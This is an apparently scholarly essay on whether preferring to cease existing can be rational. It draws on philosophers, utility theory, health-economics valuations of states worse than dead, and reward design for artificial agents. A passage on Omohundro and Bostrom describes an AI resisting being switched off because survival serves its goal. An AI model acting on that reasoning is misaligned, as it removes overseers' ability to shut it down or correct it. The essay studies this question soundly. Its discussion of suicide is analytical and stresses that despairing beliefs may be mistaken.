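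### Hume and Schopenhauer

David Hume's posthumous essay *Of Suicide* is mostly a reply to religious objections. As Cholbi explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume argued that if it were wrong to interfere with the laws by which God governs nature, it would also be wrong to treat a disease or divert a river. He also thought that sickness and misfortune can make continued life worse than death, and that the natural fear of death would keep people from acting on this thought without careful deliberation. He was too confident about the second point, since the suicidal patients Clarke describes are often ambivalent and see fewer options than they have.

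Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) argues more generally that reason discovers facts and works out how to achieve things, but cannot supply an agent's ultimate aims, which come from the passions. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason "for me to chuse my total ruin" to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. On this view, a preference for non-existence can't be irrational in itself. It is still open to rational criticism if it depends on a false belief, such as the belief that a treatable pain will never end, or if dying would not bring about what the agent wants.

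Arthur Schopenhauer, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, thought that life consists of endless striving that never brings lasting satisfaction. He rejected the usual moral objections to suicide but still regarded it as a mistake. In *The World as Will and Representation* he argued that people who end their lives want to live and are dissatisfied only with their conditions, so their act affirms the striving it seems to reject. He thought the only real release was to stop willing altogether, which he associated with saints and ascetics.

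Part of Schopenhauer's argument depends on his metaphysics. He believed that a single will underlies everything, so one individual's death leaves it untouched. Without that belief, death would seem at least to end the individual's striving. His psychological point does not need the metaphysics, and it fits Cholbi's claim that suicidal people nearly always want something other than death itself. A person who wants a different life has reason to look for ways to change the one they have. Schopenhauer's position also shows that someone can judge existence to be bad, and even think it would have been better if nothing had lived, without concluding that a rational person should end their life.

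### What intelligence adds

None of these philosophers thought that a more intelligent agent would necessarily have different ultimate aims. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point explicit in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about what highly capable artificial agents might want. His *orthogonality thesis* states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

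If the thesis is true, intelligence does not commit an agent to valuing its own survival for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent could want above all to keep existing, want above all to stop, or have no preference either way. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Evidence about how people's intelligence test scores relate to suicide would not settle whether the thesis is true, because humans share much of their psychology with each other that other possible agents might lack.

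An agent that does not value survival for its own sake may still value it as a means to its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not play chess afterwards. Bostrom generalised this argument to agents with goals that extend into the future. In many situations, such a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still there to work on it.

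Suppose that an artificial agent cares only about whether a certain forest is still standing in a hundred years. We assign utility 1 to the forest's survival and 0 to its loss, whether or not the agent still exists. Let $p_{\text{stay}}$ be the probability that the forest survives if the agent continues to exist, and $p_{\text{stop}}$ the probability if the agent does not. The expected utility of staying is

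$$EU(\text{stay}) = p_{\text{stay}} \times 1 + (1 - p_{\text{stay}}) \times 0 = p_{\text{stay}}$$

and the expected utility of stopping is $p_{\text{stop}}$ by the same reasoning. The agent therefore prefers to stay only if $p_{\text{stay}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{stop}}$. The following numbers are invented to show how this depends on the circumstances.

| Situation | $p_{\text{stay}}$ | $p_{\text{stop}}$ | The agent prefers to |
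|---|---|---|---|
| It is the forest's only warden | 0.90 | 0.60 | stay |
| Its cooling system uses water that the trees need | 0.45 | 0.60 | stop |
| A better warden is ready to take over its post | 0.90 | 0.95 | stop |

Only the first row matches Omohundro's argument. In the other two rows, the agent has the same goal but prefers to stop existing. If the two probabilities were equal, it would be indifferent.

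We can also give the agent a small final preference for survival by adding 0.1 to the utility of every outcome in which it still exists. When a better warden is available, staying scores 1.00 and stopping scores 0.95, so the agent now prefers to keep its post. It still prefers to stop when it is using up the trees' water, because staying scores only 0.55 and stopping scores 0.60. An observer who saw the agent keep its post in the first situation could not tell whether it had this extra preference.

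Greater intelligence can affect both probabilities. A more capable warden protects the forest better, which raises $p_{\text{stay}}$ and makes its survival more useful. But it may also be better at training or building a successor, which raises $p_{\text{stop}}$. Bostrom notes that a software agent able to make exact copies of itself might not care much about any particular copy. It would have more reason to ensure that some agent with its goal continued to exist. So an intelligent agent won't necessarily try to preserve itself, although survival will be useful for many goals in many situations. Researchers now have formal results about when artificial agents would avoid or accept being switched off.

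Applying the second and third rows of the table to a person would be a serious mistake. The warden has only one goal, places no value on its own life and knows the probabilities. People have many goals, and most require them to be alive, such as seeing friends or finding out how their children turn out. Cholbi mentions that people in despair may believe they are a burden to others. Such a belief can seem certain and still be false.

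### Ends that better reasoning might correct

We took the warden's goal as given and asked only how to achieve it. Derek Parfit thought reason could also criticise goals themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the Tuesday operation will hurt just as much as it would on any other day, and that he will hate it at the time. His preferences are consistent and he has made no factual mistake, but Parfit argues they are irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

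In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit developed this into a theory that reasons come from facts about the things we might want. On this view, the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever they happen to desire. Hume would deny this. Sharon Street, whose view is closer to Hume's, argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that if we carefully imagine a fully coherent agent with these preferences, the agent will seem very strange to us but not mistaken.

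Parfit's view would count against some preferences for non-existence. An agent that ranked its own end above every possible future, including long and happy ones, and could give no reason for this, would resemble the man who ignores Tuesdays. Better reasoning should lead it to change its mind. But an agent that preferred a shorter life to more years of nothing but agony would be responding to the kind of fact that Parfit thought gives us reasons. So would someone who wanted to go on living because they expected their suffering to ease. On his theory, whether the preference is rational depends on what continued life would contain and whether the agent has good evidence about it.

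Discussing the Tuesday example, Bostrom says he doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational. The man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Parfit was writing about rationality in the reasons sense, so he and Bostrom could both be right. Greater intelligence would correct an irrational end only if there were reasons that do not depend on what the agent wants, the agent could recognise them, and recognising them changed what it wants. Intelligence might help an agent recognise such reasons, but it is not clear that recognising them would change what it wants. An agent could understand perfectly well why people think a good future is worth having, and use that to predict their behaviour, while still caring only about its forest.

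## What does a utility function say about ceasing to exist?

Decision theory takes an agent's ends as given, even ends that Parfit would criticise. A utility of −5 for ceasing to exist doesn't measure how bad that would be, because the zero point of a utility scale is chosen for convenience. The same is true of the Celsius scale, where 0 is the freezing point of water rather than absolute zero.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

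In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent an agent's preferences under risk. They considered *lotteries*, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. We write $L \succcurlyeq M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, $L \succ M$ if it strictly prefers $L$, and $L \sim M$ if it is indifferent. The lottery $pL + (1-p)M$ gives a chance $p$ of $L$ and otherwise gives $M$. In modern form, the theorem has four axioms:

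1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $L \succcurlyeq M$ or $M \succcurlyeq L$. The agent can rank everything, though it may be indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if $L \succcurlyeq M$ and $M \succcurlyeq N$, then $L \succcurlyeq N$.
3. *Continuity*: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then for some $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
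4. *Independence*: for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0, $L \succcurlyeq M$ if and only if $pL + (1-p)N \succcurlyeq pM + (1-p)N$. Mixing the same thing into both lotteries does not change their order.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$L \succcurlyeq M \iff EU(L) \ge EU(M)$$

where $EU$ is expected utility calculated with $u$. We can build the function from the continuity axiom. Choose two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally, and give the better one 1 and the worse one 0. Any outcome between them gets the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and taking the gamble. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, a paper about the role of death in health economics, stress that the choice of these two outcomes is arbitrary. Once we have given them values, the agent's preferences determine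 all the others.

Choosing different values changes the numbers by a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every utility by a positive number and adds a constant:

$$u'(o) = a\,u(o) + k, \qquad a > 0$$

Because probabilities add up to 1, every expected utility changes in the same way, so the agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is considering an operation with an 80% chance of restoring full health and a 20% chance of death. We can represent the patient's preferences with either column of numbers below. Each number in the second column is 12 less than the corresponding number in the first.

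| | $u$ | $u - 12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 10 | −2 |
| Life with the illness | 7 | −5 |
| Death | 0 | −12 |
| Operation (expected utility) | 8 | −4 |

The operation's utility is higher by 1 in both columns. Every number in the second column is negative, even though this patient would much rather live with the illness than die. We therefore can't interpret a negative utility until we know what has a utility of 0.

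### Choosing the zero point

For questions about non-existence, the natural convention is to give ceasing to exist a utility of 0. We then call a state *negatively valued* if the agent ranks it below ceasing to exist. The convention does not fix the size of the units, so we can still multiply every utility by a positive number.

This zero represents where a living agent ranks a possible future in which it no longer exists. It does not describe how things are for the agent in that future, so it is compatible with Luper's view that a corpse has no level of welfare. Sampson and colleagues also distinguish *dead*, which is a state, from *death*, which can mean an event. Giving the state a value of 0 does not assume that the event of dying matters to nobody.

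Agents can also have preferences about how and when they stop existing. If an agent would rather die at 80 with its affairs in order than with them in chaos, the two outcomes need different utilities, and only one of them can be 0. Health economists avoid this difficulty by valuing periods of time instead. They give a state a negative value if spending more time in it makes a life worse, all else equal.

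Someone who expects a period of negative value may still prefer living through it to dying before it, if what follows is good enough. Suppose someone values a year of severe illness at −0.25 and a year after recovery at 0.8. Two years of illness followed by ten years of recovered health come to −0.5 + 8 = 7.5, far above 0. The sum assumes that we can value each period separately. This assumption can fail, as in Carruthers's example of the writer who dislikes every hour of work but still wants to have written the book.

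### What happens if the agent leaves death out?

Some people would prefer to give ceasing to exist no number at all. If there is nothing it is like to be dead, why not calculate an average over the futures in which the agent is alive? Consider a choice between two options, with utilities already measured from the zero point. Option A gives 10 for certain. Option B gives a 1% chance of 11 and otherwise death. An agent that averages only over the futures it survives will calculate

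$$\frac{0.01 \times 11}{0.01} = 11$$

for option B and choose it over A, accepting a 99% chance of death for one extra unit. An agent that sets death at 0 will calculate 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.11 and choose A.

Leaving death out of the calculation gives the same result as assigning it the average utility of the futures in which the agent survives, which is 11 in option B. This implied value changes with the gamble, so it would be 500 if survivors received 500. An agent with a single fixed value for death would choose B only if that value were above about 9.99, which would make death almost as good as option A.

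The policy also violates the independence axiom. Let $B^*$ be a lottery with a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of death. The survival-averaging agent values it at 11 and prefers it to A. Now suppose we replace each option with an even chance of that option or a poor life worth 1. A becomes worth 5.5. $B^*$ becomes a 25% chance of 11, a 25% chance of death and a 50% chance of 1, so its average over survival is (0.25 × 11 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.75, or about 4.3. The agent now prefers the mixture containing A, although we mixed the same life into both options. So no utility function can represent this agent's choices, whatever value it gives to death. The average is also undefined for an option that makes death certain, because it divides by the probability of survival, which is zero.

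The same idea appears in a debate about quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, every possible result of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. The philosopher Peter Lewis argued that, if this were true, people facing mortal danger should ignore the branches in which they die. Papineau rejects this argument in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*. Someone might accept it because they think only experiences have value, so outcomes without experiences can be dropped. Papineau replies that he could reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death, even if no one ever sees it. More importantly, expected utility depends on how outcomes compare. If a future is valuable because of the experiences it contains, a future without them is worth less, and the calculation has to include that difference.

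Another possible motive is the thought that, because people who survive a danger know afterwards that they survived, they should have been certain of it beforehand. Papineau answers that people should use the chances that hold when they decide. If a danger had a 50% chance of killing someone when they decided, their later knowledge that they survived doesn't change that chance.

### How health economists measure states worse than dead

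Health economists need a zero point to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They count *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), multiplying the time someone spends in a health state by the value of that state. Full health is valued at 1 and being dead at 0, so four years at 0.5 make 2 QALYs. One early index, which Fanshel and Bush published in 1970, treated death as a total loss of function, so no state could rank below it. Two years later, George Torrance and colleagues suggested that some states might be worse than death. Torrance's *Health States Worse than Death* reports that researchers in several countries, using several methods, found people who ranked some chronic conditions below death.

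Most of these rankings come from members of the public imagining a condition. They do not establish how good life is for someone who has the condition, or how that person ought to value it.

One way to measure such a ranking is the *standard gamble*, which follows directly from the continuity axiom. If a respondent ranks a health state $s$ above being dead, the researcher offers a choice between $s$ for certain and a gamble with a chance $p$ of full health and otherwise death. The value of $s$ is the $p$ at which the respondent is indifferent. If the respondent ranks $s$ below being dead, death becomes the certain option, and the gamble has a chance $p$ of full health and $1-p$ of $s$. At the point of indifference, the two options have equal expected utility:

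$$0 = p \times 1 + (1-p)\,u(s)$$

$$u(s) = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the respondent is indifferent when $p = 0.2$, then $u(s) = -0.2/0.8 = -0.25$. The worse the state seems, the higher the chance of full health they will want before accepting the gamble. The value is −1 at $p = 0.5$ and −9 at $p = 0.9$, and it has no lower limit.

Researchers often impose a lower bound. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D*, which concerns a widely used health questionnaire, describes a survey that recorded the value as $-p$, so that no answer could fall below −1. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average, but the numbers are no longer von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With $u(s) = -0.2$, the gamble in our example has an expected utility of 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which contradicts the respondent's report of indifference.

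The same survey shows that death can play a small part in the measurement. Respondents compared only the worst of their six health states with death. They valued the other five by comparing them with full health and the worst state. Suppose the worst state has a value of −0.25, and someone is indifferent between another state and a gamble with a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of the worst state. The other state then has a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.5.

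Many people find probabilities hard to think about, so Torrance and colleagues developed the *time trade-off*, which uses years instead. A respondent compares ten years in a health state with a shorter time in full health. If seven healthy years seem just as good, the state has a value of 0.7. For a state that the respondent ranks below being dead, Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, describe a different comparison. One option combines $t_h$ years in full health with $t_s$ years in the state, and the other is to die immediately. At indifference,

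$$t_h \times 1 + t_s \times u(s) = 0, \qquad u(s) = -\frac{t_h}{t_s}$$

Two healthy years and eight years in the state give −0.25, the same value that the gamble gives at $p = 0.2$, because the share of time in full health replaces the probability.

The order of the years can affect the answers. If the healthy years come first, respondents may assume they could avoid the bad years. The Measurement and Valuation of Health study, which produced the first UK values, therefore put the bad years first. But some respondents then had to imagine recovering fully from a condition they associated with terminal illness.

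That study measured time in units of three months, which set the lowest possible value at −39. Someone gave a health state that value (−9.75/0.25) if they would accept three months in it only in exchange for nine years and nine months of full health. Tilling and colleagues point out that the minimum would have been −9 with whole years and about −119 with single months. Many analysts rescale negative values to between −1 and 0, after which they no longer measure the same thing as the positive values.

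A newer method, *lead-time* trade-off, adds years of full health before the state. In the usual version, a respondent gives the number of years in full health, $x$, that would be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. The value of the state is $(x - 10)/10$, so if $x$ is 7.5, the value is −0.25. The lowest possible value is −1, when $x$ is 0. *Composite* time trade-off uses the original method for states that a respondent considers better than being dead and the lead-time method for states they consider worse.

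### Current values and who they describe

The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A *value set* converts the answers into a single number, using the preferences of a sample of the public. The older version of the questionnaire has three levels of severity for each question, and the newer version has five.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports a new value set based on composite time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments offer good value for the health service, has required the use of this set in standard adult analyses since 27 August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) compares the new set with earlier ones.

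| Value set | Lowest value | Share of adults in England below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, three-level (1997) | −0.594 | 1.5% (2014 survey) |
| England, five-level (2018) | −0.285 | 0.7% (2017 survey) |
| UK, five-level (2026) | −0.567 | 1.2% (2017 survey) |

NICE never adopted the 2018 values, because an independent review criticised the interviews and the statistical model. According to *Valuing health-related quality of life*, those values put 5.1% of possible health states below being dead, compared with over a third in the older UK set. Two value sets for overlapping populations can therefore differ widely on which states are worse than dead. Very few people are in such states. Among those who described their own health as very bad, the average score was 0.243 with the new UK values, well above 0.

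The scale affects which treatments look worthwhile. The benefit of extending someone's life depends on how far their health state is above 0, whereas the benefit of improving their health depends on the distance between their states before and after treatment. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that the new values are higher on average and closer together. In a sample of 39 past decisions described in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), switching to the new values lowered the cost per QALY of cancer medicines by a median of 12%, but raised it by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that improved health without extending life.

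People in a health state often value it more highly than people who imagine it. A Swedish postal survey of more than 6,600 people aged 65 and over found that 1.8% were in states with negative values on the older UK scale. About 45% of this group said they were happy or fairly happy, and 46% called their lives at least quite satisfactory. They were worse off than other respondents by these measures, but their answers don't suggest that most of them saw their lives as worse than being dead.

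We might expect such a gap because people adapt to illness and learn what they can still do, while someone imagining the illness may think mainly of what they would lose. In a time trade-off question, the health state also lasts for years without improvement, whereas a real patient may recover or get better care. But happiness is different from a preference for living longer, so we can't tell from the Swedish answers how these people would have answered a time trade-off question. Governments that use the public's values usually defend this by saying that taxpayers fund the health service. That might justify using the values to set budgets, but it would not make them accurate descriptions of patients' preferences.

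In composite time trade-off interviews, more severe states do not reliably get lower negative values. *Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death* analyses studies from five countries. In Singapore, where 32.6% of values were negative, the average positive value fell from 0.89 to 0.21 as severity increased, but the average negative value rose.

This could happen even if every respondent gave lower values to worse states. Suppose Ann values a severe state at −0.5 and Ben values it at 0.1. The average of the negative values is −0.5. For a more severe state, Ann says −0.6 and Ben says −0.1. Both values have fallen, but the average of the negative values has risen to −0.35 because it now includes Ben's. The method of questioning also seems to matter. *Assessing a dire fate* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 198 people to four versions of the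 gamble and time trade-off. Procedures that asked the same kind of question about every state tracked severity better. But using lead-time trade-off throughout also produced more negative values than the composite method did, so we cannot treat the number of states valued below 0 as independent of the question.

Tilling and colleagues describe similar evidence from the first UK study. The differences in value between adjacent states were at least twice as large around 0 as elsewhere, and few states had values just above or below 0. People may really see a sharp divide there. But the interviewers asked early on whether respondents would rather die immediately or live in the state for ten years, and Tilling and colleagues suggest that this stark question may have led people to exaggerate their dislike of the state.

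Because of these problems, Sampson and colleagues recommend leaving death out of the valuation tasks. They argue that the difference between two health states is the same size wherever we put the zero. Analysts could give 0 to the worst state instead and still count no QALYs for people who have died. This seems a reasonable policy for a health service, and it would ensure that keeping someone alive never counted as a loss. But it would not work for our question, because the scale would no longer show whether a person ranks a state above or below ceasing to exist.

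If every respondent's scale puts being dead at 0 and full health at 1, averaging across people also treats the distance between them as equally important for everyone. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not justify this, since each person's utilities can be multiplied by a different positive number without changing the preferences they represent. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* discusses this problem and proposes a different way to line up people's scales. The problem does not arise for a single agent deciding about its own future.

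### The constant in models of a whole life

Economists who study saving and spending usually add up the utility of each year's consumption. A common choice is

$$u(c) = b - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is consumption and $b$ is a constant. If everyone in the model lives for the same number of years, $b$ makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every plan. Economists can safely set it to 0, and textbooks often leave it out.

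The value of $b$ matters once the length of life can vary. Each additional year of life adds $b - 1/c$ to the total, while a year in which the person is dead adds 0. If $b = 0$, then $u(c)$ is negative at every level of consumption, so every extra year lowers the total. Someone with $c = 1$ has a utility of −1 per year, which comes to −40 over 40 years and −80 over 80. Multiplying their consumption by 1,000 would raise this to −0.001 per year, which is still below 0. The model would therefore describe someone who always prefers a shorter life, but only because it leaves out the constant $b$.

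The economist Charles Jones models an agent for whom research usually raises consumption but has a small chance of causing a fatal disaster. He explicitly sets the utility of death to 0 by convention and adds a constant to the utility of consumption. The constant is a substantive claim about how much the agent values being alive.

We can estimate it from what people will give up to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose there is a small probability $\varepsilon$ that someone will miss the next year of life, and they would pay at most $x$ to remove the risk. Removing it gains them $\varepsilon\,u(c)$, and paying costs them about $x\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c) = 1/c^2$ is the utility of a little more consumption. Setting the two equal gives the value of a year of life in units of consumption:

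$$\frac{x}{\varepsilon} = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)} = bc^2 - c$$

Suppose the person's current consumption is 1 and their choices imply that a year of life is worth four times that. Then $b - 1 = 4$, so $b = 5$. If $b$ were 0, the year would be worth −1, and the person would pay to lose it.

In practice, economists often use the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 100,000 people would pay £50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £5 million to prevent one expected death. The figure summarises how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which any of them would agree to die.

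Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use standard preferences of this kind to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health. As people get richer, extra consumption in any one year becomes less useful, so they have more reason to buy additional years. In our example, doubling consumption to 2 raises the value of a year of life from 4 to 5 × 4 − 2 = 18. Hall and Jones cite earlier work including Sherwin Rosen's *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988).

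The estimate of $b$ is reliable only near the consumption levels of the people whose choices were used to calculate it. With $b = 5$, utility falls below 0 when consumption is less than 0.2, so the formula implies that anyone living on less than a fifth of the original amount would be better off dead. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the formula was chosen for convenience and the data included no choices by people that poor.

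Even with a well-chosen constant, the standard model implies risk neutrality about the length of life, as Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) note in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*. If every year has the same utility and the agent does not discount the future, an even chance of living 20 or 60 more years is exactly as good as 40 years for certain, though someone might reasonably prefer the certain 40.

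*Recursive* models allow for this. They combine the utility of the present year with a risk-adjusted value for whatever may follow. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, fit such a model to estimates of the value of a statistical life. They find that when life has a positive value, people who are more averse to risk save less and buy fewer annuities, which pay an income until death. This is because dying early is the worst outcome for them, and spending more while young makes it less bad.

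In a recursive model, we cannot always choose the zero point freely. Suppose the risk adjustment takes the harmonic mean of the possible future values. For an even chance of 10 or 5, this gives about 6.7, below the ordinary average of 7.5. But if one possibility is death, with a value of 0, the harmonic mean is 0 however unlikely death is, so a one-in-a-million risk of death counts the same as certain death. Removing death from the formula would avoid this, but the average would again include only the outcomes in which the person survives.

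The slides *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings* compare models that use powers to adjust for risk, as the harmonic mean does, with models that use exponentials. An exponential adjustment avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every possible value adds the same constant to the result. According to the slides, a realistic value of life also rules out the common simplifying assumption that multiplying all consumption by the same number leaves preferences unchanged. In our example, a year of life was worth four times annual consumption when $c = 1$, but nine times when $c = 2$.

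### Must an agent be able to rank its own end?

All of these methods assume that an agent can compare ceasing to exist with any other outcome. They also assume that when an agent ranks three outcomes, there is always some gamble between the best and the worst that it values exactly as much as the middle one. Both assumptions are harder to defend when one of the outcomes is death.

Completeness requires the agent to rank its own end against every possible future, including futures unlike anything it has known. Someone may have no such ranking, or may think the two options are on a par. We can represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, saying that the agent prefers one outcome to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose they all assign 0 to being dead, but one assigns 0.2 to a particular future and another assigns −0.1. The agent then prefers neither that future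 nor death. It need not be indifferent between them either, just as someone torn between a career in music and one in law need not be indifferent between the two. A person pressed for an answer would give one, but it might not reflect a preference they already had.

I don't think an agent is irrational if it refuses to rank two futures it cannot imagine, because it has not contradicted itself. Completeness makes the mathematics simpler, but it is harder to defend than transitivity as a requirement of reason.

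Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Suppose the best outcome is an ordinary life plus one pound, the middle outcome is the same life without the pound, and the worst is death. The axiom requires that the agent accept some sufficiently small probability of death in return for the pound. Many people say they would accept no risk for so little. But if death has a utility of 0, an ordinary life has a utility of 10 and the pound adds one millionth, the acceptable risk is only about one in ten million, and people take larger risks whenever they drive across town to see a friend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that humans do not have consistent preferences about rare and very bad events. That may be true, but the axiom is meant for an ideal agent.

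An agent could violate the continuity axiom by treating death as infinitely bad. Any option that risked death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent could not rank a tiny risk above a large one. A more sensible agent would first minimise the probability of death and consider other things only to break ties. Such preferences are consistent, but no single real-valued utility function can represent them. This agent would never accept a tiny extra risk of death to see a friend.

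The same problem can arise in the other direction. If a time trade-off respondent would not accept even a moment in some state, whatever else came with it, their answer implies that the state is infinitely bad. One such answer would make the sample's average minus infinity, so researchers replace it with a finite number, which represents a preference the respondent did not express.

The prospect of enormous benefits can also lead an agent that values life very highly to accept almost certain death. *The Lifespan Dilemma* starts with an 80% chance of an unimaginably long life and a 20% chance of dying within an hour, then offers a vastly longer life in exchange for a slightly lower chance of survival. If utility can grow without limit, a long enough life will always compensate for cutting the chance of survival by 1% of its current value. After a thousand such trades, the agent's chance of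 surviving the hour is about 1 in 29,000.

An agent can avoid this if its utilities have an upper limit. Suppose that the limit is 100 and the life already on offer is worth 99.5. A trade that multiplies the probability of survival by 0.99 is then worth at most the equivalent of 99, so the agent refuses it. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the general problem of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and show that allowing unlimited or infinite payoffs leads to further difficulties. An agent can prefer ceasing to exist over a particular terrible future whether or not its utilities have limits.

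### Representing a preference without justifying it

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and it ranks ceasing to exist above some future, its utility function will give that future a lower number than ceasing to exist. We derived the numbers from the ranking, so they cannot explain why the ranking is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that utility might measure how much an outcome is preferred or how *preferable* it is. On the second reading, utilities could provide reasons, but we would need some other way to find out what is preferable.

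Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that representation theorems cannot even show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. These theorems prove that we can describe an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms as if it maximised expected utility. Whether an agent ought to have such preferences depends on separate arguments for the axioms.

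*Life and Death* (2015) uses the methods of economics to defend some of Epicurus's views against the utilitarian approach that welfare economists usually take. Using the mathematics does not commit anyone to a particular view of death.

Two people might each value their expected future at −0.25 and being dead at 0. One has good evidence that nothing can relieve their pain. The other has a treatable depression and wrongly believes that it will never lift. Their utility functions could be identical, because a utility function doesn't show whether the beliefs behind it are true, how long the preference has lasted, or whether the person wants death itself or only an end to the pain. If the second person learned that treatment was likely to work, they would be considering a different future from the one they had valued at −0.25.

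## What do artificial agents do when ending their own run is an option?

People who design artificial agents also have to assign a value to an agent's ceasing to exist, and they can do so without noticing. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a number called a *reward* after each action and learns to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose a run lasts ten steps unless the agent ends it at the start, which earns no reward. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns 0.2 per step, and another earns 0.6. The designer then subtracts 1 from the reward for every step, perhaps to make the agent work faster.

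| | Original total | After subtracting 1 from each step | After subtracting 10 from each total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy earning 0.2 a step | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Policy earning 0.6 a step | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Ending the run at once | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The two policies keep their order after the change, but ending the run at once now ranks above both. The earlier result that adding a constant to every utility leaves preferences unchanged does not apply here, because the designer subtracted 10 from each ten-step run and nothing from the run that ended at once. If the value of ending had also fallen by 10, as in the last column, it would still be the worst option.

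Economists make the same mistake when they leave the constant out of models where people's lives differ in length. The effect depends on the size of the change. Subtracting 0.4 from each step would give totals of −2 and 2, so the agent would rank ending its run above the worse policy but below the better one.

### A robot in a grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence gives a well-known example of this effect. A robot moves around a three-by-four grid with one blocked square. Two squares are exits that end the run, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The robot receives a fixed reward for every other square it enters, and its best policy depends on the value of that reward.

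Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, describes how a robot's route through a grid with two exits, worth +1 and −1, changes with the reward for each step. At −0.04 a step, the robot takes a long route to the +1 exit to avoid slipping into the −1 exit. If the penalty is several times larger, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit despite that risk. If the penalty is larger still, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. If the reward for each step is positive, it avoids both exits and keeps moving around the grid forever.

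Gao puts the threshold for taking the nearest exit at −1.6284, the figure in the textbook's third edition. The fourth edition gives −1.6497, and we can check which is right. According to a hint in an exercise from the textbook's chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, the value of any fixed policy is a straight-line function of the step reward, so the best policy changes where the lines for two policies cross.

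The last square where the best choice switches to the −1 exit is the one next to it that also lies on a short route to the +1 exit. From there, heading for the +1 exit means entering about 0.930 more ordinary squares on average, but it raises the robot's average exit reward by about 1.534. Heading for the −1 exit becomes the better choice once the penalty per step exceeds 1.534/0.930, or about 1.65. This agrees with the fourth edition.

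Gao's headings for these cases, which include "When life is painful" and "When life is good", are only a way of remembering the policies. The robot need not feel anything, and the step reward is a number someone chose.

### Death as missing probability

In both examples, the designer specified the value of ending the run. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents for which nobody has specified this value. It uses AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI starts with a class of possible environments that includes every one a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates these weights as it receives *percepts*, each consisting of an observation and a reward, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

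Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e)$$

Here $\nu(e)$ is the probability of percept $e$, given everything that has happened so far and the action the agent has just taken. If one percept has probability 0.5 and the only other has probability 0.3, then $L$ is 0.2.

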